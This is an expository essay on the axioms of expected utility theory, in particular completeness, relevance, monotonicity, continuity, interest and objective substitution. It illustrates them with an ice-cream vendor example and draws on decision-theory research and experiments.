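The vendor can pick a pitch by tossing a coin, or take the first one on the list, without thinking it at least as good as the others. A common argument for completeness is that she has to choose something, even if it is to rent no pitch at all, but she can do that without having a ranking.

A bolder argument for completeness is to define preference by choice, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him. On his definition, if the vendor takes B when offered A or B, she considers B at least as good. This makes completeness almost automatic, but it makes transitivity a much stronger assumption. The vendor might take B over A on Monday, A− over B on Tuesday and A over A− on Wednesday. Her choices would then form a cycle, even though she clearly prefers A to A− and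 has no view about the other two pairs.

People's choices do not fit a single ranking very well. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets at many different prices. Only 20 made choices that some utility function could reproduce exactly, though more than two-thirds came within 10% of their budget of doing so. The participants had to pick a portfolio every time, so the experiment cannot distinguish incomplete preferences from other sources of inconsistency.

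Choices also cannot reveal preferences that people never get to act on, such as the vendor's ranking of lotteries that no one will offer her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose it without ranking the other four. Some economists therefore assume less. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2016), in *What Are Asset Demand Tests of Expected Utility Really Testing?*, derive expected utility for an investor who ranks only the payoffs available under one fixed set of probabilities, to avoid assuming preferences over every possible distribution.

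The remaining argument for completeness is that expected utility requires it. Expected utility assigns each option a number, and any two numbers can be ranked, so any two options must be rankable too. Economists therefore have a reason to want the axiom, but the argument doesn't give the vendor any reason to think she is making a mistake.

### Doubts from the founders

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the axiom. They wrote that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither say which of two options he prefers nor say that they are equally desirable. They thought a theory without completeness was still possible, using what they called a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they found this less satisfactory and did not work it out.

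In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He wrote that, like some of the others, it describes real life inaccurately, but unlike them it is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Some decisions are purely hypothetical, and others are too complex for anyone to have a feeling about. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the odds were reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact odds at which they would switch.

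Aumann showed that much of utility theory still holds without completeness. There is still a utility function that gives x a higher expected utility than y whenever the person prefers x to y. But x can have the higher expected utility without being preferred, because the function also ranks pairs of options that the person does not. Several different functions meet this condition, and none of them shows which pairs the person leaves unranked. In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if the preferences satisfy a stronger form of continuity.

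Anyone who rejects completeness must also weaken Myerson's continuity axiom. That axiom says that if $0 ranks between +$50 and −$50, some mixture of +$50 and −$50 is exactly as good as $0. Aumann's cocoa drinker would not name this kind of switching point. Suppose every lottery ranks somewhere between a best one and a worst one. Continuity then gives each lottery an equally good mixture of the best and the worst. Monotonicity ranks these mixtures by how much weight they put on the best, and transitivity extends that ranking to the original lotteries. The other axioms therefore imply completeness in this case.

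### Many utilities or many probabilities

The theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind came half a century later. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, replace the single utility function with a set U of them. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every function in the set:

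p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for all u in U.

If the functions disagree, the person cannot rank the two lotteries. Dubra and colleagues prove that preferences have this form whenever they are transitive, count every lottery as at least as good as itself, and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. Their continuity axiom requires that if p is at least as good as q at every stage of a sequence, it is also at least as good in the limit. The theorem covers any finite set of prizes and also establishes how far the set U is unique. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when every function in either set is a sum of non-negative multiples of functions in the other set plus a constant, or a limit of such sums.

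In the vendor's case, let each function in U be a weighted average of a pitch's two scores, with weight w on takings. A scores higher than B if w is above 1/2, and A− scores higher than B if w is above 9/16. If the set includes every weight from 0 to 1, she can rank neither A nor A− against B. If she thinks about it and narrows the weights to between 0.6 and 0.7, she prefers A to A− and A− to B, so she can rank all three.

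The economist Truman Bewley instead attributed gaps in a person's preferences to her beliefs. In his model, as Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) describe it in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, the decision-maker has one utility function but a set of probabilities, and she prefers an option only if every probability in the set favours it. For example, the vendor deciding whether to order ice cream has utilities of 1 for +$50, 0.6 for $0 and 0 for −$50. If she can only say that the probability of good weather is between 0.5 and 0.7, she cannot rank ordering against not ordering. If her range is 0.65 to 0.8, she orders. Even with a known probability of 0.65, she could not rank the two options if she could only say that the utility of $0 was between 0.6 and 0.7.

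Both kinds of gap can occur in Myerson's framework and in Anscombe and Aumann's. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that removing completeness from the Anscombe–Aumann axioms leaves a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on the state. Restricting the set to ordinary pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function, requires a stronger axiom of state independence.

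These theories rule out some options but often leave a person several she may choose. Their recommendations can also be odd. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the vendor gets A or B. Her expected score is 6 for both takings and pleasantness, so for every weight w she prefers the coin toss to a pitch D that scores 5 on both. But she cannot rank either A or B against D, so whichever pitch she gets, she will not prefer it to D.

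*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) generalizes this oddity. Negative dominance is the principle that someone should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Complete preferences that follow expected utility always satisfy it. The paper proves that the principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Someone who gives up completeness may therefore have to give up more of expected utility theory, or accept that a coin toss can be better than D even though neither of its results is better than D.

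### Gaps, ignorance and vagueness

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some valuable options are incommensurable. By his test, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and something could be better than one without being better than the other, as with the vendor's pitches. A career in law and a career as a clarinettist may be another example. Raz also thought that some gaps in our rankings are part of what we value. In his view, someone who is willing to put a price on a friendship does not fully understand what it is to be a friend. This gives a person a reason to leave friendship and money unranked, even if she could rank them by thinking harder.

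Ruth Chang agrees that sometimes neither option is better and the two are not equally good, but she denies that such options are incomparable. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than a hopeless painter she calls Talentlessi. She imagines improving him in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks no small step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. She calls them "on a par". The vendor's pitches are a counterexample to the principle about small steps, at least for preferences. The vendor prefers B to a pitch that scores 2 on both scales, but raising the other pitch's takings to 3 is enough to make the two incomparable. Parity also violates Myerson's axiom, because neither option is at least as good as the other.

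Defenders of completeness often reply that apparent gaps are due to ignorance. If you cannot tell which of two jars holds more beans, adding one bean to the first will not settle the question, yet one jar may still hold more. Similarly, the vendor might have a definite preference that she has not discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such a gap uniquely resolvable, and distinguishes it from gaps she could settle in several ways and gaps she could not settle at all. The reply works for uniquely resolvable gaps. But if an hour's reflection could lead her to prefer either A or B, depending on what she thought of first, it is hard to see what she was ignorant of.

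Someone who doesn't know which option is better must still choose under uncertainty. If the vendor thought A and B equally likely to be better, and by the same amount, expected utility would make her indifferent, and a small improvement to either one should make her prefer the improved option. If it doesn't, she must be unable to say how likely each is to be better, so her beliefs are incomplete as well as her preferences.

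In 1997 the philosopher John Broome argued that the gaps in a ranking are cases of vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and there may be no exact salary at which one career becomes better than another. On a common theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds under every reasonable way of making its terms precise. Each way of making the vendor's preferences precise gives some weight w and therefore a complete ranking, so "A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A" is true, even though neither half is true on its own. Axiom 1.1A therefore holds as worded, but it doesn't follow that one utility function describes her, because each way of making her preferences precise gives a different one. In practice, the result is the same as having a set of utility functions.

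### A pump that forces nobody

Incomplete preferences are also vulnerable to a money pump, which Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson discusses. The vendor has pitch A. The market manager offers her B for it, and she accepts, since she does not prefer A to B. He then offers her A− for B, and she accepts, since she does not prefer B to A−. She ends up with A−, although she prefers A and could have kept it.

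This pump is weaker than the ones against cycles. Someone with cyclic preferences wants to make the exchanges and can escape only by acting against a preference, whereas the vendor can refuse either exchange without doing so. But if each exchange is rationally permissible, the vendor can act rationally at every step and still end up with something worse than she started with, even though she knew both offers in advance.

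She can avoid the money pump by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one she turned down earlier. Once she has given up A for B, she may keep B but may not trade it for A−.

If she knows what offers are coming and looks ahead, the rule never makes her act against a preference. To do so, it would have to forbid some option X, because X is worse than an option Y she turned down, and leave her with an option Z that is worse than X. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than Y. But if everything she could get by going on was worse than Y, she would have chosen Y. This reasoning fails if an offer takes her by surprise, although a loss caused by surprise is hard to blame on her preferences.

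The main objection is that the rule makes the rationality of a choice depend on the past. Suppose the council gave the vendor's cousin the park pitch, and the cousin never had a chance at A. The vendor and the cousin have the same preferences and both hold B, and the manager offers each of them A−. Under the rule, the cousin may accept but the vendor may not. This violates Gustafsson's principle that only what can still happen bears on whether a choice is rational.

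The rule has a better defence than habit. At the start, the vendor has three possible plans, ending with A, B and A−. The last is worse than the first, so she can rule it out, pick one of the others and carry it out. When the second offer comes, her preferences allow her to accept or refuse, so she can follow her plan. A resolute person with cyclic preferences has to stick to her plan when she would rather abandon it, which is much harder to justify. But anyone who thinks that plans shouldn't affect choices once circumstances have changed will reject both ways of sticking to a plan.

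The rule has two drawbacks. The vendor must remember every option she has turned down, and the rule prevents only results that are strictly worse. Suppose that after exchanging A for B she is offered a pitch C that scores 7 for takings and 3 for pleasantness. The rule allows her to take C because it is slightly more pleasant than A. Compared with A, she will then have given up 3 points of takings for 1 point of pleasantness. No single weighting supports both exchanges, since B is at least as good as A only if takings have a weight of 1/2 or less, and C is at least as good as B only if they have a weight of 7/12 or more. By her own standards she has lost nothing, because she does not prefer A to C. She could avoid such sequences by always using the same weight, but then she would choose exactly as someone with complete preferences does.

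### Looking for gaps in people's choices

Incomplete preferences are hard to detect because most experiments make people choose and then treat the choice as a preference. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) let students at Maastricht University bet on a ball from an urn with a known mixture of red and black balls, bet on a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture, or leave the choice between the two bets to a fair random device. A winning bet paid €15. The students faced this decision 21 times, as the known urn went from 100 red balls to none in steps of five. Someone with a single probability for the unknown urn should be indifferent at most once.

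The researchers excluded 20 of the 55 students for making plainly bad choices at the two ends of the scale, though the results were similar with everyone included. Of the remaining 35, 48% used the random device at least twice. A second experiment replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, and 90% used the device at most once, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the first result. A third experiment raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. Students then used the device at higher winning probabilities for the known urn, as Bewley's model predicts.

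Some people may like to randomize, because betting partly on each urn limits their exposure to the unknown one. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. Among participants with the puzzling pattern, the choices of about half fitted only incomplete preferences, those of about a third fitted only a liking for randomizing, and the rest fitted both. About half of all participants showed the pattern, so roughly a quarter of all participants were clear cases of incompleteness.

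Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 Americans online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was and $14 if it was not. Participants could rank either gamble first, rank them the same, or say that they did not know. The researchers used the answers to estimate what each participant would choose in a question the participant had not seen, and paid them based on that choice. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate so that participants did not have to make up a preference.

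Of the participants, 39% said they did not know at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They seemed to understand the difference between not knowing and ranking two gambles the same. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. They also tended to say "don't know" about very different gambles and "the same" about similar ones. Unclear beliefs were not the main cause, because when Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probabilities, almost as many (37%) said they did not know at least once. That points to uncertainty about how much risk they wanted to take.

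Participants also answered the same questions without the last two options. Intransitive choices rose from 1.7% of strict preferences to 4.0% of choices, which supports the idea that forcing people to choose causes some of the inconsistency found in experiments. In 14% of cases, people who had stated a strict preference now chose the other gamble. If these reversals count as hidden gaps, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is probably much too high, because inattention could account for many of the reversals. Even when one gamble paid more whatever the word was, participants failed to rank it first 11% of the time. But reversals were most common in the questions where other people most often said they did not know, which inattention alone would not explain.

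In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues offered participants a choice of headsets and let some of them pay a small fee to decide later. Of those given this option, 35% used it. Those who could defer chose more consistently than those who had to decide at once. Deferring is weaker evidence of incomplete preferences than saying "I don't know", because someone may wait in the hope of learning what she likes.

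*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) criticizes Nielsen and Rigotti's payment method because it does not guarantee that participants do best by answering honestly, and because participants could not tell the algorithm that they wanted to randomize. In its own experiment, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and they could randomize by choosing the probability of betting on each shape. For each bet, they also stated the known chance of winning that they considered equally good, and they could give a range instead of a single number. Everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, so any inability to rank the two bets must come from unclear beliefs about which shape is larger.

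Participants' answers fitted ordinary expected utility in 53% of rounds. They gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those, their answers did not fit even a very general class of complete preferences that allows people to like hedging. Bewley's model did better. Under that model, someone who gives a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for one shape should give 0.3 to 0.6 for the other, so that the four numbers average 0.5. The average was within 0.01 of 0.5 in about half of the rounds with a range. Halevy and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test a particular theory of incompleteness.

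Two of their pairs of shapes separate indifference from incomparability especially well. One pair was squares and the other was rectangles, with almost the same areas. People picked the larger shape about equally often in both pairs, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. With the squares, half of the participants valued both bets at exactly 0.5, as someone who is indifferent would. With the rectangles, which differ in height as well as width, only 18% did, and 54% gave a range.

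## Relevance, monotonicity, continuity and interest

A person could have a complete and transitive ranking for every event and still prefer a smaller chance of the better prize to a larger one. Monotonicity rules this out. Under relevance, her ranking given an event cannot depend on what would have happened if that event had not occurred. An observer needs continuity and interest to measure her utilities and probabilities.

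### Relevance: what would have happened otherwise

Myerson's axiom 1.2, relevance, is that if f(x|t) = g(x|t) for every prize x and every state t in S, then f ~_S g. Suppose the ice-cream vendor can choose one of two free vouchers. Voucher f pays $50 in good weather and nothing in bad weather, and voucher g pays nothing in either. If she learns that the weather will be bad, relevance requires her to be indifferent between them, because both will pay nothing.

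This axiom lets Myerson speak of the utility of a prize in a particular state. Once the vendor knows that it will rain, she must rank lotteries only by the probabilities they give to prizes in the rain. Her utility for $50 in the rain is therefore the same number regardless of what the lottery would have paid in sunshine.

The obvious objection is that people care about what might have been. When it rains, the vendor may prefer to hold g, because with f she would think about the $50 she might have had. Or suppose she must choose between two contracts for her assistant. They cost her the same in good weather, but one sends him home unpaid if it rains. On a fine day she might still prefer to have signed the kinder contract.

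The standard reply is to describe the prizes more fully, so that "$0" and "$0 after missing $50" are different prizes. But Myerson's model includes every way of assigning prizes to states, so one lottery now gives the vendor "$0 after missing $50" in every state. This lottery is impossible, because she cannot have missed $50 if no state would have paid it, yet completeness requires her to rank it against all the others. She might manage this by imagining the disappointment on its own, since a feeling can have other causes. That is harder with the contract, where she cares about what she agreed to do to her assistant as well as how she feels.

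Economists often use "regret" in another sense, to mean the comparison between what a person's option paid and what another option would have paid in the same state. This kind of regret is compatible with relevance. The two vouchers pay the same in the rain, so if it rains, the vendor has no reason to wish she had taken the other one. This regret is more of a threat to transitivity. As Tversky and Kahneman (1986) point out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, transitivity may fail when the consequences of an option depend on what a person compares it with.

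Relevance is also weaker than Gustafsson's principle that only what can still happen bears on whether a choice is rational. Suppose the vendor promised to pay a neighbour $10 if it rained, in return for $20 if it did not. It rains, and she pays because she thinks the arrangement was worth keeping. Paying and refusing give her different prizes in the rain, so relevance doesn't apply and she doesn't violate it by keeping her promise.

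### The lost theatre ticket

Before stating any axiom, Myerson assumes that an option is fully described by its final outcomes and their probabilities. He tests this assumption with a version of an example from Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which someone arrives at a theatre and finds that she has lost something. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) asked one group what they would do if they had lost a $10 ticket, and another group what they would do if they had lost a $10 note before buying a ticket.

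| What she has lost | If she buys a ticket | If she does not | Share who would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $10 ticket | sees the play, $20 poorer | misses the play, $10 poorer | 46% of 200 people |
| A $10 note | sees the play, $20 poorer | misses the play, $10 poorer | 88% of 183 people |

The final outcomes are the same in both rows, but almost twice as many people would buy a ticket after losing the note. If the two groups were alike, at least 42% of people would answer the two questions differently. Kahneman and Tversky explain this by mental accounting. People count the first ticket as part of the cost of seeing the play, so a second one raises the cost to $20, which many think is too much. They do not count the lost note, which only makes them feel slightly poorer.

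These answers do not violate relevance or any other axiom on Myerson's list. If prizes are final outcomes, the theatregoer chooses between the same two lotteries in both rows, so a single ranking implies the same answer in both. The model cannot describe the preferences of someone who would buy in one row but not the other. Tversky and Kahneman call the missing assumption invariance, meaning that different descriptions of the same decision should lead to the same preference. They say it is so basic that theorists assume it tacitly when they describe the options, rather than stating it as an axiom.

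A defender of the theatregoer can say that the two rows differ in more than their description. As Kahneman and Tversky note, paying twice for the same ticket may be more annoying than losing $10 in cash. If that annoyance is a legitimate part of the prize, there are four different prizes and no inconsistency. People may also have answered out of habit, even though the question stated that the ticket could not be recovered. A lost ticket sometimes turns up, and it is then worth nothing to someone who has already bought a replacement, whereas a recovered banknote keeps its value.

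Further evidence suggests that many people would revise their answer. When Kahneman and Tversky gave both questions to the same people, those who had first considered the lost note became more willing to replace the lost ticket. Considering the ticket first did not make people less willing to buy after losing the note. This suggests that, on reflection, people find it sensible to think of the lost ticket as lost cash, but not the reverse. The result doesn't show that someone who has considered both questions and still minds paying twice is making a mistake.

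Other framing effects are harder to defend. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 of them for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22% of a second group preferred the same programme to the same gamble when told that 400 people would die under it.

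They also asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% made the opposite choices, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750 and so are $10 better in either case. When another 86 people saw the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. The axioms apply only to people who have worked out which lottery they are choosing, and the first group had not. Their choices can't be defended by adding an extra prize such as annoyance to the outcomes.

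### Monotonicity and the pleasure of danger

Axiom 1.3, monotonicity, is that if f ≻_S h and 0 ≤ β < α ≤ 1, then αf + (1−α)h ≻_S βf + (1−β)h. For example, if the vendor prefers $50 to nothing, she prefers a 30% chance of $50 to a 20% chance. In the theorem, monotonicity ensures that a prize has only one utility. The vendor's utility for $0 is 0.6 because $0 is as good to her as a lottery with a 60% chance of +$50 and a 40% chance of −$50. Raising the chance of +$50 to 61% would make the lottery better than $0, and lowering it to 59% would make it worse, so her utility for $0 can't be any other number.

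Some rules for choosing between gambles look reasonable but violate the monotonicity axiom. Suppose an investor scores each gamble by its average payoff minus 0.02 times its variance, which measures how spread out the payoffs are. A free ticket with a 25% chance of $100 has an average payoff of $25 and a variance of 1,875, so it scores 25 − 37.5 = −12.5. Having no ticket scores 0. The investor would refuse a free chance to win $100, which is a good reason to change the rule rather than the axiom.

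A mountaineer is a more serious counterexample to monotonicity. She prefers living to dying, but she would rather go on a climb with a one-in-1,000 chance of death than stay safely at home. She therefore seems to prefer a mixture of life and death to life for certain. The usual reply is that a successful climb gives her more than survival, such as the view and the sense of achievement. There are therefore three prizes: surviving a climb, dying on one and spending the day at home. Accepting a small chance of dying on a climb for the sake of a large chance of surviving one is consistent with monotonicity.

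We could test this reply by offering her a better rope that halves the risk. If she takes it, she satisfies monotonicity once the prizes are described properly. But she might refuse it because she enjoys the danger. In that case, surviving a one-in-1,000 risk is a different prize for her from surviving a one-in-2,000 risk, or any other. Climbs with different risks are then never mixtures of the same two prizes, so her choices among them can't violate monotonicity. The reply saves the axiom only by making it useless for predicting her choices or advising her.

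A concern for fairness can have the same effect without any thrill. Someone may prefer letting her friend pay for dinner to paying herself, but like tossing a coin for it better than either. For her, winning the toss is a different prize from letting her friend pay. This redescription adds fewer prizes, because she may care only that the toss was fair, in which case one extra pair is enough.

Strict objective substitution makes monotonicity redundant, whatever the two weights are. The general proof splits each mixture into a part that they share and a part with weight δ = α − β:

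αf + (1−α)h = δf + [βf + (1−α)h]

βf + (1−β)h = δh + [βf + (1−α)h]

The bracketed parts are identical and have total weight β + (1−α) = 1−δ. If δ is less than 1, dividing the bracket by 1−δ gives a lottery c, and the two mixtures are δf + (1−δ)c and δh + (1−δ)c. She prefers f to h, and c is as good as itself, so by strict objective substitution she prefers the first mixture. If δ equals 1, the mixtures are f and h, and she prefers f by assumption.

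Monotonicity does not imply strict objective substitution. Suppose a person gives each prize a utility and a "vividness", and scores a lottery by its average utility, weighting each prize by its probability times its vividness. Prize A has utility 5 and vividness 1, B has utility 4 and vividness 3, and C has utility 0 and vividness 1. She prefers A to B, by 5 to 4. But an even chance of A or C scores 2.5, while an even chance of B or C scores (3 × 4)/(3 + 1) = 3. Mixing both with C reverses her preference, which violates substitution. Her preferences still satisfy monotonicity, because shifting probability from a lower-scoring lottery to a higher-scoring one always raises the score. The intuition that a higher chance of the better lottery is preferable therefore gives little support to substitution.

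### Continuity: $2, $1 and death

Under Axiom 1.4, continuity, if f ≽_S g ≽_S h, then g ~_S γf + (1−γ)h for some γ between 0 and 1. If f is the best prize, with utility 1, and h is the worst, with utility 0, then γ is the utility of g.

The continuity axiom excludes infinitely good and infinitely bad prizes, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. The notes call the axiom "purely technical", but it isn't, because whether any prize is infinitely bad depends on what people value. Their version requires that if someone prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse. This follows from Myerson's version and monotonicity, since a mixture with slightly more weight than γ on f is better than g, and one with slightly less is worse.

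Suppose a person prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death. Continuity requires some probability γ at which she is indifferent between $1 and a lottery that gives her $2 with probability γ and death with probability 1−γ. This γ cannot be 1, because she prefers $2 to $1. So she must be willing to accept some chance of death for one more dollar, which many people find absurd.

However, that chance can be tiny. Suppose someone would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for $10 but no less. If her minimum payment shrinks in proportion to the risk, she would accept a one-in-10-million risk for $1, so her γ is about 0.9999999.

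Some people may insist that no amount of money is worth any risk to life. Someone with this strict priority ordering ranks lotteries by the probability of survival, and considers expected winnings only when those probabilities are exactly equal.

| Lottery | Probability of survival | Expected winnings | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 for certain | 1 | $2 | first |
| $1 for certain | 1 | $1 | second |
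| $2, with a one-in-a-million chance of death | 0.999999 | $1.999998 | third |

She ranks the third lottery below the second however small the chance of death is, but ranks it first when that chance is zero. No γ makes her indifferent between the third lottery and $1, so her preferences violate continuity.

Her preferences satisfy Myerson's other axioms for known probabilities. She can rank any two lotteries, and her ranking has no cycles. Mixing lotteries does not change her ranking, because a mixture's probability of survival and expected winnings are weighted averages of those of its parts. All these axioms can hold while continuity fails, so continuity, unlike monotonicity, is not redundant.

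One reply is that people often accept small risks of death for small sums. Kahneman and Tversky asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to another shop to save $5 on a $15 calculator, and 68% said yes. There is a little over one death on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles, so a 20-mile round trip carries a risk of roughly one in 5 million. If people make such trips for $5, they do not seem to give survival strict priority over money.

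This is weak evidence of what they would choose after thinking about the risk. Only 29% would make the same trip to save $5 on a $125 calculator, although the danger and the saving were the same. Kahneman and Tversky also report that people either greatly overestimate the importance of very small probabilities or ignore them, and the drivers may never have thought of a crash.

A better reply is that few of those who object to the lottery between $2 and death would want to live by a strict priority ordering. Almost everything we do slightly changes our chance of survival, including which street we walk down and whether we go out at all. Two options are almost never exactly equally safe, so someone who put survival strictly first would almost never get to consider money, friendship or pleasure.

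She could instead ignore any chance of death below one in 10 million. This violates monotonicity, because removing a one-in-20-million chance of death would not be an improvement for her. It also violates continuity, because her preference still jumps at the cut-off. Small risks can also add up, like the steps taken by the man in Quinn's example. If she considers each offer separately and accepts a one-in-20-million risk for $1, she may do so 20 million times, which would give her about a 63% chance of dying before the end.

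### Utility as an ordered list

Without continuity, the utility of a prize can be an ordered list of numbers. In the example, $2 has the utility (1, 2), $1 has (1, 1) and death has (0, 0). The first number represents survival and the second represents money. To compare two lotteries, we average each number, weighted by the probabilities, and compare the first averages. We compare the second averages only if the first are equal. This is called lexicographic utility because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

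Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have a lexicographic utility representation. With finitely many prizes, a finite list of utilities is enough. Lexicographic utility can also represent an infinitely good prize, such as salvation in Pascal's wager, since any chance of it outranks every worldly prize.

Assigning each lottery a single number cannot represent this strict priority ordering. If the probability of survival is s, the expected winnings can be anything from s to 2s dollars. Each value of s would therefore need a stretch of the number line that overlaps no other. This is impossible because every stretch contains a fraction, and there are more possible values of s than fractions.

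For any finite set of lotteries, though, we can represent a strict priority for survival with a single number. We score each lottery by K times its probability of survival plus its expected winnings in dollars, with K large enough that money only breaks ties. We therefore cannot tell from any record of a person's choices whether she gives survival strict priority or just an enormous weight. Continuity is thus a harmless modelling assumption for most purposes, but no experiment can confirm it. The difference between strict priority and enormous weight still matters for advice about tiny probabilities, and for proposals to give artificial agents one goal that strictly outranks the others.

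### Interest: states in which nothing matters

Axiom 1.7, interest, is that for every state t in Ω there are prizes x and y such that [y] ≻_{t} [x]. In other words, the decision-maker would care which prize she received if she knew that t was the true state. This applies even to states she considers impossible, such as snow in July.

Suppose we add a third state to her decision about ordering ice cream, in which she dies during the night. She has no heirs and does not care what happens to her money, so all the prizes are equally good to her in that state. Her preferences then violate interest, even if she dreads the state itself, because the axiom requires her to prefer some prize to another within each state.

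Her choices then cannot reveal how likely she thinks the state is. If she dies, every prize has the same utility, k. In the other two states, her utilities are still 1 for +$50, 0.6 for $0 and 0 for −$50.

| Probabilities of good weather, bad weather and death | Expected utility of ordering | Expected utility of not ordering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 + 0.1k | 0.54 + 0.1k | 0.06 |
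| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4k | 0.36 + 0.4k | 0.04 |

She orders the ice cream in both cases, and k cancels out. k also cancels out for any other two lotteries, and the difference between them in the second case is two-thirds of the difference in the first. She therefore ranks them the same way in both cases, even though she thinks death is four times as likely in the second.

The roulette wheel does not help either. A ticket that pays $50 if she dies is worth nothing to her, so she would prefer a ticket on the wheel even if we marked only one slot. We would conclude that her probability of dying was zero, whether she thought it was 1% or 40%.

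Leaving the third state out of Ω solves the problem for this decision. The remaining probabilities then measure how likely she thinks good weather is if she survives the night, which is all that matters for ordering ice cream. Leaving it out would not work if she were deciding whether to see a doctor. For that decision, we can make death a prize, as in the example with $2 and $1, so that her options can differ in how likely they make it.

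## Objective substitution: mixing with known probabilities

Someone who weights each prize by how vivid it is can satisfy monotonicity and continuity, yet reverse her preference between two lotteries when she mixes each of them with the same third one. Myerson's two axioms of objective substitution rule this out:

- 1.5A: if e ≽_S f, g ≽_S h and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, then αe + (1−α)g ≽_S αf + (1−α)h.
- 1.5B: if e ≻_S f, g ≽_S h and 0 < α ≤ 1, then αe + (1−α)g ≻_S αf + (1−α)h.

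Suppose the ice-cream vendor's wholesaler will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to stock ice cream or lemonade. For the vendor, ordering either product, if he stocks it, is at least as good as ordering nothing. By 1.5A, a standing order for whichever he stocks is also at least as good for her as ordering nothing. If she strictly prefers ordering ice cream to ordering nothing, then the standing order is strictly better by 1.5B.

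The more familiar independence axiom mixes two lotteries with the same third one. Under this axiom, for any lottery h and any α above zero, f ≽_S g exactly when αf + (1−α)h ≽_S αg + (1−α)h. Both directions follow from Myerson's axioms. If f ≽_S g, then the first mixture is at least as good as the second by 1.5A, because h is at least as good as itself. For the converse, suppose the first mixture is at least as good as the second, but f ≽_S g is false. Then g ≻_S f by completeness, so the second mixture is strictly better by 1.5B, a contradiction.

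Independence and transitivity in turn imply 1.5A. If e ≽_S f and g ≽_S h, then αe + (1−α)g is at least as good as αf + (1−α)g, which is at least as good as αf + (1−α)h. If e is strictly better than f, the first comparison is strict, which gives 1.5B.

The weak axiom (1.5A) is not enough without the strict one (1.5B). Suppose the vendor judges every lottery by the worst prize it might bring. She prefers $50 to $0, but if we mix each equally with −$50, the worst prize in both mixtures is −$50, so she is indifferent between them. Her preferences satisfy 1.5A but violate 1.5B, which requires her to strictly prefer the mixture containing $50.

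When preferences are complete and transitive, 1.5B implies 1.5A. Only the case of indifference needs a proof. Suppose p ~ q, but ½p + ½r ≻ ½q + ½r. If we mix q into the first lottery and p into the second, each with weight 1/3, then by 1.5B the first result is strictly better. But both results consist of p, q and r with weight 1/3 each, so a lottery would be better than itself. The same proof works for other weights. The proof fails without completeness, because the two original mixtures might then be incomparable, so anyone who doubts completeness needs 1.5A as a separate axiom. 1.5A is also more convenient for proving the expected-utility theorem, where Myerson replaces a prize inside a lottery with something equally good.

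### Wanting to switch after the draw

Myerson justifies objective substitution by arguing that anyone who violates it would be sure to want to reverse her choice later. Suppose a person prefers e to f and g to h, but prefers αf + (1−α)h to αe + (1−α)g. She chooses the mixture she prefers, and a ball is drawn from the urn. If the ball is black, she gets f but would rather have e, and if it is white, she gets h but would rather have g. She knew before the draw that she would want to switch whatever the ball's color, so it is hard to see why her original choice was a good one.

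The draw must be independent of the state. If the wholesaler stocks ice cream only when he has heard a good forecast, his choice is evidence about the weather, and the vendor may reasonably change her mind when she learns what he chose. Myerson's mixtures rule this out because their weights are the same in every state.

She must also care only about the overall probability of each prize, not whether one draw or two produced it. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this the reduction principle. The paper suggests that the dispute over independence between Savage and the French economist Maurice Allais could instead focus on transitivity and reduction.

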